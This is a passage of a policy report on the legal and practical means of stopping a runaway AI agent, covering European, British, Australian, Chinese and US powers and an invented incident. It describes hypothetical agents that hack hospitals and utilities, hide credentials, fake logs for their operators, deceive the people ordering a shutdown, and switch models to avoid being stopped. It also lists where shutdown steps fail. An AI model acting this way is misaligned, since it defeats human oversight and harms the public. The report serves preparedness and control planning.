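Data-protection authorities have stopped AI services faster than any other European regulator. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. "Processing" covers almost anything a company can do with data, including copying and storing it.

Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. Ten days earlier, a fault had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, and OpenAI blocked Italian users about a day later. The service returned on 28 April after OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to training on their data.

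The Garante acted almost as quickly against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It asked for information on 28 January 2025, and DeepSeek's companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called the answer completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data at once. OpenAI had obeyed the earlier order because it wanted to keep its European business, but a company that denies the regulator's authority and has no assets in Europe may not obey. In June 2025, Berlin's data-protection commissioner tried to get around this problem by reporting DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

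Italy could act alone against OpenAI in 2023 because the company had no main establishment in the EU. OpenAI has since set one up in Dublin, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads on most cross-border cases involving the company. Another country's authority can still act urgently, but its measures last at most three months and apply only in that country.

Neither Italian order stopped a model from running, and OpenAI kept serving ChatGPT outside Italy. An order about an internal agent would similarly restrict what the developer could do with certain people's data. The developer might still have to switch the agent off to comply, because if it has lost control of the agent, it cannot promise that the agent will avoid European personal data. Anthropic was in a similar position in June, when it could obey a limited order only by shutting down completely.

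Data protection authorities can act only if the GDPR applies to the developer and some of the records are personal data. They would have no reason to act if an agent disrupted a power station without processing personal data.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no AI statute like the EU's. In a severe emergency the government could use Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows it to make temporary law without waiting for Parliament. The Act defines an emergency as one of three things:

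- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the UK or one of its parts or regions;
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment there;
- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security.

Damage to human welfare includes death, injury, damage to property, and disruption to supplies of money, food or energy, or to communications, transport or health services. An agent shutting down hospital systems would clearly cause such damage, but one that had copied a company's customer records would not.

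In the UK, the monarch makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them if waiting for the monarch would cause serious delay. The minister must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law may be too slow or too weak. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow officials to take or destroy property. A regulation could therefore ban anyone from running a named model in the country or make a data centre disconnect its machines, provided it was proportionate to the emergency.

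Emergency regulations expire after 30 days, though the government can make new ones. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations expire seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Ministers did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when they relied mainly on public-health law. They would probably hesitate to use it for a single company's agent unless essential services were failing.

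The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister intervene only when someone is gaining control of a company or an asset, so it does not apply when a developer has merely lost control of its own agent. Artificial intelligence is one of the 17 sectors in which buyers must notify the government of certain deals. The minister can freeze a deal with an interim order while reviewing it, and can later block it or attach conditions. The Act could therefore help if a foreign buyer were trying to acquire the developer or a copy of its weights.

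The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would give ministers a more suitable power. The Secretary of State could direct a regulated organisation to act against a cyber threat to national security, for example by isolating a system, if the direction was necessary and proportionate. The Bill would also regulate large data centres, including those that companies run for themselves, if they have at least 10 megawatts of computing load. It could therefore cover a developer's own British data centre, which NIS2 probably would not.

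The Bill was still before Parliament in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. Before relying on the directions power, an official should confirm on Parliament's site that the Bill has become law and that the power is in force. Some MPs backed an amendment to let the government turn off data centres and AI models, evidently because they doubted that the power went far enough.

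Two existing powers could help in the meantime. Under the Communications Act 2003, ministers can direct Ofcom, the communications regulator, to suspend or restrict a provider's service to protect public safety or national security. That could cut off a data centre, but the centre's other customers would lose service too. The data-protection regulator can order an organisation to stop processing personal data, and in urgent cases can require compliance after 24 hours.

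### Australia

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 goes further than British or EU law in one respect, because it lets a government agency operate a company's computers itself. The government designed these "government assistance" powers for serious cyberattacks. The Home Affairs minister can authorise their use, on an application from the head of the department, only if four conditions are met:

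- an incident has happened, is happening or is about to happen;
- it has affected or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset;
- there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security;
- no other regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

None of these requires proof that somebody intended the attack, so officials would avoid the problem that American prosecutors face with an accidental escape.

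The Act then provides three powers, each more intrusive than the last:

1. **Information.** The department can direct a company to hand over information about the incident.
2. **Directions.** The department can direct the company to do something or to stop doing it. The minister must first be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps to deal with the incident, and that the direction is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.
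3. **Direct intervention.** The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, can access the company's computers, install software, change or delete data, and disconnect machines. The minister must be satisfied that a direction would not be enough, and the prime minister and the defence minister must both agree.

Before authorising a direction or an intervention, the minister must consult the company unless the delay would frustrate the response. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, but the minister can issue another. Since amendments in 2024, the first two powers have also covered serious incidents other than cyberattacks, but direct intervention is still limited to cyber incidents.

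The Act applies to critical assets in sectors such as energy, transport, health care, and data storage or processing, so an AI developer is not automatically covered. A data centre can be a critical asset if it stores or processes data commercially for a government body or, in some cases, for another critical infrastructure operator. A laboratory that uses a data centre only for its own research would not qualify.

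Once an agent has seriously affected a critical asset, the minister's directions can extend to other assets in the covered sectors, even ones that are not critical. If an agent running in a commercial data centre in Sydney were disabling a power network, the minister could probably authorise action at the data centre as well as at the power company. A purely private laboratory would have a stronger argument that it is outside the data-processing sector.

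These powers would have been of little use in the Medicare breach. The damage was slight, and Services Australia could take the site offline without anyone's permission. The model was in the United States, where the Signals Directorate has no power under the Act to enter or disconnect anything.

Australia also has a National Emergency Declaration Act, passed in 2020 after severe bushfires. A declaration can last up to three months and makes it easier for ministers to use emergency powers in other laws. It does not itself authorise anyone to shut down a computer system.

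### China

Chinese officials can use broad emergency law as well as rules written for AI. The rules for generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Regulators can also have internet companies block a foreign service that breaks Chinese law. Neither power applies to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

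The Cybersecurity Law covers more companies, because a "network operator" includes the owner or manager of a private network. After a cybersecurity incident, the authorities can require an operator to take technical and other measures to remove the danger and keep it from spreading. That wording seems broad enough to let them order a developer to stop a runaway agent. For major threats to public security, the law also allows temporary restrictions on communications in a particular region if the State Council, China's cabinet, decides on or approves them. It sets no maximum duration for these restrictions. Officials used such measures before the law existed, when they cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots in July 2009.

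China's general Emergency Response Law gives local governments another way to stop a system. In an accident or disaster, they can prohibit or restrict the use of equipment and facilities, and halt business activities that could make the harm worse. They must end these measures once the danger is under control. These powers do not depend on whether the company has released a product.

The central government has begun to extend this framework to AI. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, trace the change through official documents. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security next to earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems of early warning and emergency response for AI. An official standards committee followed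 in September with emergency guidelines for generative AI services, which grade incidents into four levels of severity. The guidelines set out what companies should do in four phases:

- prevention and preparedness;
- monitoring and early warning;
- response and rescue;
- recovery and reconstruction.

The guidelines are voluntary and aimed at service providers. Zhang and colleagues also find that China's current AI measures mostly address harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. They recommend requiring developers to decide in advance which dangerous capabilities would trigger which safeguards. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already has such "red lines", and crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development.

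China's handling of the ride-hailing company Didi suggests that a lack of detailed rules would not slow officials down much. In July 2021 the internet regulator opened a security review of Didi and barred it from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The ban on new registrations lasted until January 2023. A Chinese developer could expect similar treatment and would have little prospect of getting a court to intervene while the order was in force.

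### The powers compared

The table gives rough estimates of speed except where the law sets a deadline.

| Power | Who can order a stop | Trigger | Speed | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | | | | |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Commission | A measure is necessary and appropriate; risk reduction also requires an evaluation | Weeks or months | None stated |
| Interim measures under the 2026 regulation | Commission | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent violation of the AI Act | Days | None stated |
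| AI Act, Article 79 | National authority, or AI Office for a developer's own system | A risky system that breaks the Act | At most 15 working days to comply, after an evaluation | None stated |
| NIS2 instructions | National cybersecurity authority | An incident, deficiency or violation at a covered company | Hours or days | None stated |
| GDPR limit or ban | Data-protection authority | Processing that appears to break the GDPR | Immediately | None in general; three months for another country's urgent measures |
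| **United Kingdom** | | | | |
| Civil Contingencies Act | The monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | Hours | 30 days; seven days after reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, if in force | Secretary of State | Cyber threat to national security | Hours or days | Depends on the direction |
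| **Australia** | | | | |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act | Home Affairs minister; the prime minister and defence minister must agree to direct intervention | Incident affecting a critical asset, with a risk of serious national harm | Hours or days | 20 days, renewable |
| **China** | | | | |
| Cybersecurity Law | Government departments; the State Council for regional restrictions | Cybersecurity incident, or a major threat to public security | Hours | None stated |
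| Emergency Response Law | The government in charge of the response | An emergency | Hours | Until the danger is under control |

Australia sets the clearest conditions for technical intervention, and the UK has the strictest time limits. China's powers are the easiest to use against a model that a developer keeps to itself. The EU has more separate powers than the others, but its officials may lose time deciding which authority can use them.

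### The Irish servers in the invented case

The developer calls the parcel company at 15:00 on Monday in California, which is 23:00 in Ireland. That night, the parcel company can disconnect its Irish servers and cancel any passwords the agent copied, without needing an order. It should copy the servers' memory and disks before wiping anything, because they may contain the missing process.

If Irish legislation under NIS2 is in force and the company hesitates, Ireland's cybersecurity authority could instruct it to isolate the machines. Without that legislation, the authority could only advise the company. Because courier firms are normally "important" companies under NIS2, any instruction would have to address a deficiency or a violation, such as leaving stolen passwords active.

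The Data Protection Commission could restrict a company's handling of customer data, but it is not obvious which company it should choose. Restricting the parcel company would disrupt deliveries without affecting the agent. The developer is the better target, since it may now hold 40,000 customers' records, but it will argue that the GDPR does not apply to it.

If the Commission thinks the GDPR does apply and people's rights urgently need protection, it can ask Ireland's High Court to suspend or prohibit the processing. It did this in August 2024 over the social network X's use of Europeans' posts to train its Grok models. Within days, X agreed in court to suspend the processing, and the case ended the next month when X made the commitment permanent. In the invented case, the Commission should ask the developer to lock the copied records away rather than delete them, because they are evidence.

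The parcel company could also go to the High Court itself. After a ransomware attack in May 2021, Ireland's health service got an injunction forbidding "persons unknown" from sharing or using the stolen data. Unlike the health service, the parcel company knows who runs the agent, so it could ask for an order forbidding the developer to use the records or enter the company's Irish systems again. If the developer had no assets in Ireland, the company would need American help to enforce the order.

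If the missing process is found on a rented machine in a Dublin data centre, the hosting company can probably suspend the machine under its contract. Irish police could seize the machine with a warrant, but Ireland's offence of accessing a computer without authority requires intent, so they might have the same difficulty as the FBI. They should ask the hosting company first and use a warrant only if that fails.

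The European Union is unlikely to act in time. If the AI Act applies at all, the case belongs to the Commission's AI Office, because the developer built both the agent and the model. On these facts, the AI Office has no European premises to inspect. Ireland planned to divide enforcement of the Act among 13 regulators coordinated by a new national AI office, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU's 'Digital Omnibus' Threatens to Weaken AI Act*, but none of them could take over this case.

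The Commission could try an interim order on the ground that the developer failed to control a systemic risk. The obvious order would keep the model off the European market, but this would have no effect because the model is not on sale. The Act also allows other measures, so the Commission could order a pause in the research, but the developer would challenge whether the Act applies and whether the Commission has the power to make such an order. Irish investigators would do better to send their server logs to California's attorney general before his hearing on Friday, because his restraining order could stop the model itself.

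## Carrying out a shutdown order

After a judge or an official signs a shutdown order, people still have to find the machines running the system and turn them off. A developer that owns all the machines can do this alone. If the developer rents them, or the system has moved elsewhere, the government also needs help from cloud providers, data-centre operators, network carriers and perhaps an electricity utility, some of which may never have heard of the system.

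An injunction generally binds the company it names, that company's staff, and anyone who knowingly helps them violate it. A cloud provider that has seen the order and keeps the agent running is taking a legal risk, though a utility that only keeps supplying the building probably isn't. The government should therefore ask the judge to name every company that must help carry out the shutdown, as the court did with the data centres that served Pricewert. Federal judges can also use the All Writs Act to make outsiders help. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order that made a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled, partly because the help was necessary and placed little burden on the company.

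### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

In their October 2026 white paper for Brown University, Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of escalation, with cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the agent | Developer, deployer | The agent hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
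| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, data-centre operator | Somebody misses one of the connections, or the legal power does not fit |
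| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the agent uses machines abroad |

Companies that use agents but don't develop them may struggle with the early steps. A Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Kiteworks sells security products and so benefits from an alarming figure, but PocketOS was also unable to stop its coding agent in time.

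The data-centre operator is the most useful outsider. Its switches sit between the backup supply and the computers, so its staff can cut power to one group of machines within minutes, even if the batteries and generators are running. They can also unplug the network cables. Without the operator's help, the government would have to approach every carrier that serves the building, and one missed cable would leave the agent connected.

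Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could make several of these steps fail at once by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown or taking over the computers that would carry it out. Officials should therefore give instructions by telephone or in person to people whose identity they can confirm, and avoid relying on the developer's internal messaging.

### A scenario without a working off switch

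In the white paper's deliberately modest main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model and adapts it for commercial hacking work. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, where many customers keep equipment. The licence limits what the firm may build but gives the model's developer no control over the agent or the hardware.

Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified account, so nobody has a full list of what it can access. It then extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent gives it false logs.

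Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state authorities could quickly and lawfully stop such a system by cutting its electricity. They regard grid disconnection as a weak backup to the courts, and complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. They considered a moderate danger because officials facing a threat to civilisation might ignore the legal obstacles.

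This scenario supports preparing data-centre operators more than it supports giving officials control of the grid. The machines are in a known building, and the operator could switch them off. The operator might hesitate because the customer is paying, has logs that look clean and could sue, but a court order would remove most of that worry.

The analysis also assumes that people can detect the agent and issue an order before it can set itself up elsewhere. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Shutdown planning helps only with the first kind. For the second, he recommends investing in resilience beforehand, so that a hostile system has fewer ways to attack.

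### Finding the machines

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Training means passing an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting its weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), while running the model takes about two.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which might occupy 100,000 advanced chips for about five months. Producing a million tokens, enough text for several novels, would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or one 250-millionth as many. If each weight takes up one byte, a single copy could run on one or two servers with eight advanced chips each. Thousands of simultaneous agents would need many more servers.

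Colgan and colleagues therefore expect the sites that could run a dangerous system to be smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have trained it. A utility knows where a training campus is because the campus uses as much power as a city. One server uses roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, too little to stand out in the power use of an ordinary data centre.

Investigators will learn more from the victims' network logs, which show where the agent connected from, and from cloud providers' billing records. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), recommends that governments and companies share more information, including by tracking computing resources. Tracking would help with large clusters, but it would have to cover quite small rentals to find a single copy of the agent.

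The program that directs the agent may be in yet another place. The law professor Thinh Nguyen argues in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that this program, called a harness, can be 20 or 30 lines long and can switch to another company's model if it loses access to the first. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. This is too pessimistic for most incidents. The harness needs a working account with the second company, which can cancel that account, and the new model may refuse the task or do it badly. Still, his argument is a good reason to warn other developers when an agent loses access to its original model.

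### Federal and state electricity law

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary act without notice or a hearing during a war or an electricity emergency. The secretary can order temporary connections between facilities and order companies to generate, deliver or transmit power. An order to send scarce power elsewhere might leave a data centre short, but the section does not mention disconnecting a customer because of what its computers are doing.

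In *The President and the Power Grid*, Klass and Owen (2026) describe how the Trump administration has stretched the Energy Department's emergency powers to stop utilities from retiring old coal plants. They object that Congress designed these powers for wartime and sudden emergencies. The coal orders show that an administration may interpret "emergency" loosely, but the orders still require companies to supply power.

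During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that the computers could keep running while leaving more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Section 215A, which Congress added in 2015, is more promising if an agent is attacking the grid itself. The president must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. This can be a physical attack, a solar storm, or a malicious electronic act that threatens the systems that critical parts of the grid depend on. The energy secretary can then order emergency measures to protect or restore the grid's reliability, again without a hearing. An order lasts up to 15 days and can be renewed by the secretary.

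If an agent were using a data centre to interfere with power stations, the secretary could probably tell the utility to disconnect that data centre. The white paper's agent has broken into utilities, which might justify such an order if the agent could disrupt their control systems. A developer could still argue that an accident is not a "malicious act". Section 215A gives the secretary no clear power to act against an agent that threatens only hospitals or banks.

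State law usually requires a utility to serve every customer in its area that pays and follows the rules. State regulators approve the grounds for disconnection, and the utility must normally give notice. It can generally disconnect a customer immediately over a dangerous electrical fault or equipment that threatens other customers' supply, but neither exception covers harmful software. A 2025 Texas law requires very large new electricity users to install equipment for disconnecting them during a power shortage. The same equipment could cut off power in an AI emergency, but the law does not authorise that use.

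A governor may have a better chance of carrying out a shutdown order. California's Emergency Services Act lets the governor commandeer private property after declaring a state of emergency, which requires extreme peril to people or property. The governor might be able to use this power to take over a data centre running an AI agent that was disabling hospitals, but this use would be new, and the owner would almost certainly challenge it.

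### Backup power

Even a lawful disconnection from the grid might not stop the computers. When a data centre loses grid power, batteries take over immediately and diesel generators usually start within a minute. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or more and have contracts for further deliveries. Some also have their own gas turbines, so they depend less on the grid.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia led about 60 data centres, together using roughly 1,500 megawatts, to switch to their own supplies almost at once. When Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day in April 2025, large data centres there ran on generators.

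Officials who disconnect a site from the grid would also have to turn off its backup generators or wait for their fuel to run out. Turning off the generators requires access to the site, and anybody with that access can switch off the computers directly. Disconnecting the site from the grid is therefore useful mainly when the operator refuses to cooperate and officials have time to wait.

### Machines abroad

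An American court can order a company under its authority to stop machines the company controls in other countries. The developer can often do this remotely in minutes. The court has no such authority over a foreign hosting company that rents a machine to the agent itself or to someone else.

Governments formally seek help from each other through mutual legal assistance, in which one country's justice ministry asks another's to collect evidence or seize property under a treaty. Requests commonly take months. They also depend on a criminal investigation, and often on the conduct being a crime in both countries, so an unintended break-in causes the same difficulty as it does for American prosecutors. Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime keep contact points open at all hours and can ask each other to preserve computer data quickly, but preserving data does not stop a running program.

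Informal requests are the best option in the first hours. CISA can call its Irish or Australian counterpart, which can explain the danger to the hosting company and ask it to suspend the machine. Neither the counterpart nor the company has to comply, and these requests work best between agencies that already know each other.

With enough preparation, police can turn off machines in several countries almost simultaneously. In Operation Endgame, in May 2024, European and American investigators took down more than 100 servers used to spread malicious software. They had planned the operation well in advance, which they could not do for an AI agent that had only just escaped.

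China is a harder case because, although it signed a legal-assistance agreement with the United States in 2000, its law forbids companies to give foreign courts or police data stored in China without official approval. The two governments have discussed a faster way to communicate about AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 their negotiators proposed a system for notifying each other of incidents that threaten national security. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to establish a communication channel, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026).

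As of early December, there was no public sign that the channel was working. On 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still saying that the two sides would establish it, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked how the text would define an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* cites the Chinese account of the meeting and reports that both sides promised more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough.

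The channel could still be valuable if it opens. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if an AI agent got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how the other government would show that it had not ordered an attack. A call within hours could help if the other side answers. In February 2023 China's defence ministry declined a call from the Pentagon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Even with that habit, an American official could only ask China to stop an AI system.

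### Harm to hospitals and businesses

Shutting down a model that only its developer uses mostly delays research, but shutting down a popular one could interrupt thousands of organisations at once. ITPro quotes a security executive who expects smaller firms to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on a single model. He has products to sell, but his reasoning is sound. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) adds that power grids and financial systems are closely interconnected, so an abrupt shutdown could have effects well beyond the model's direct customers.

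Shutting down a model may delay patient care if a hospital uses it to sort urgent scans or assign staff, whereas a hospital that uses it to draft letters can go back to writing them by hand. The closest comparison is the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and led hospitals to postpone procedures. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models is a poor guide to such disruption because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it.

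Officials can often reduce this harm by stopping less than the whole model:

- The company can cancel one agent's credentials and block its connections.
- It can switch off tools and long-running tasks while the model continues to answer questions.
- It can move customers to an older version.
- It can keep a service for hospitals running on isolated machines for a fixed period.

Switching off tools deserves particular attention because a model that only returns text to a doctor cannot enter another company's server by itself, even if it has the same weights as the agent that did.

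Narrow measures also make it easier to act early. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so officials will often have to decide before they understand what is happening. They will be more willing to cancel one agent's access on weak evidence than to disconnect every customer, and they can reverse the decision with little disruption if they were wrong.

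A narrow measure works only if investigators know what to target. If the agent has credentials that nobody has found, cancelling the known ones may achieve little and give the agent time to spread. An official who starts with a narrow measure should set a short deadline, perhaps a few hours, and have the order for a full stop ready.

### The invented case after the judge signs

Suppose the California judge signs the restraining order at 14:00 on Friday 11 December. Cancelling individual credentials has not located the missing process, and no hospital or outside business uses the model, so pausing every copy except the isolated one is reasonable.

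- **14:00 to 15:00:** The developer blocks new jobs and cancels every credential the agent held. Engineers pause the remaining copies, save their memory for investigators and then stop them.
- **By 18:00:** The developer's cloud provider, if it has one, lists every machine rented through the developer's accounts. It suspends any that the developer cannot explain. The order should name the provider unless it has already agreed to help.
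- **Friday evening:** Data-centre staff check the power meters on each group of machines. If one should be idle but is using a lot of electricity, somebody inspects it in person. The agent altered a log, so a separate meter is a useful check on the developer's account.
- **Over the weekend:** The parcel company and investigators watch for anyone trying the cancelled passwords or connecting from the agent's old addresses.

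If the process is found on a machine that the developer rents in Dublin, the order already requires the developer to stop it. If someone else controls the machine, Irish officials can call the hosting company, although it will be after 22:00 there.

Nobody should cut the building's grid connection. The developer's machines would switch to backup power, and any other customers in the building would be at risk if their own equipment failed to switch.

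If nobody finds the process by Monday, the pause should stay in place while the search continues. A lack of visible activity could mean that the process can no longer use the model it depended on, or that it is using a copy nobody has found.

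## What the company can challenge in court

A company ordered to stop its system usually has to obey first and sue afterwards. Only a judge can suspend the order, and the judge will weigh the danger of leaving the system running as well as the legal arguments. A company that is right about the law may therefore still have to keep its system off for months.

The company can argue that no statute authorises the order, that it had no hearing, that the government owes it compensation, or that the order restricts or punishes speech. In its 2026 dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic made all of these arguments except the one about compensation.

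### Two rulings on Anthropic's designation

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. On 9 March Anthropic challenged one designation in a federal district court in San Francisco and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

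In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She blocked the measures on 26 March, and an appeal reached the Ninth Circuit on 2 April, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and granted a permanent injunction (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

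The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on 25 September, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The vote was two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the court did not apply Lin's reading of the statute in her case, because the two laws define the risk differently, but did not reject that reading either.

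| Question | Judge Lin, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did Hegseth use? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person", even without hostile intent |
| Did the skipped procedures matter? | Yes | No, the error was harmless |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
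| What happened to the designation? | Lin struck it down | It remains in force |

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government needed to win under only one of the two laws, since either one puts contractors that rely on Anthropic's models at risk.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

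Both cases concern what the government and its contractors may buy. Judges may be more sceptical of an order that stops a company from using its own system, but they may also be more cautious about suspending the order if the system is still breaking into computers.

### Orders that go beyond the statute

An emergency can be a reason to use an existing legal power, but it does not create a new one. In *Youngstown*, the 1952 case that President Truman lost over his seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. Five years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. A president who ordered a laboratory to shut down without relying on any statute would probably lose for the same reason Truman did.

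Most orders will cite a statute, so the company has to show exactly how the order exceeds it. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's *Youngstown* claim partly because Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. Its narrower argument about Hegseth's announcement did better. The government conceded that he had no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and Lin held that a social media post could still be a binding order.

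A company can also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of vast economic and political importance. This would be a good argument against an order halting every frontier model in the country, but a weaker one against an order pausing one research model for a few days, which is a much smaller decision.

The government would reply that the doctrine does not apply to national-security cases, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in a 2025 opinion. The Supreme Court has not settled the point, though three justices relied on the doctrine in the February 2026 tariff case.

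Courts may also read an unclear statute in the government's favour when security is at stake. The D.C. Circuit did so in September, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

A company's best argument is usually about the statute, and a real danger doesn't weaken it. The danger matters more when the company asks a court to suspend the order. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against the prospect of judges managing military technology during an active conflict. A company whose agent was still running uncontrolled in a hospital network would find it even harder to get a suspension.

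### Export controls and the Legion lawsuit

Federal courts normally review agency decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, exceeds the agency's authority or skips a required procedure. The government's whole case against Anthropic rested on a four-page memo written after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. Lin found that officials had changed their explanation during the lawsuit, and that the record did not show which less intrusive measures they had considered.

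A company would struggle to make those arguments against an export-control order because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the sections on judicial review. A company can still bring constitutional claims. It can also argue that the agency acted entirely outside its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute, but the Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed.

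This matters a great deal for an order like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June. The government's claim that remote use of a model is an export looks weak, but acting on a weak reading of a statute is not necessarily a clear violation of it, so a court might leave in place an order it would have struck down under ordinary review. The company could also ignore the order and challenge it as a defence if the government sought penalties, but that would be a very risky way to get a ruling.

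The first known lawsuit against the June order came from a customer, the legal software maker Legion LegalTech, which sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, Legion asked a judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its platform, and argued that the order went beyond the export-control statute.

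Legion also argued that the model is protected as "informational material". But that protection comes from sanctions law, and the Harvard Law Review essay points out that export-control law has no equivalent.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can ask the court to dismiss the case as moot (no longer a live dispute). Legion could reply that he kept the right to reimpose them. An official should check the docket before citing the case, because the complaint contains only Legion's allegations.

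### Acting before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government deprives anyone of liberty or property, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing three things:

- the importance of what the company would lose;
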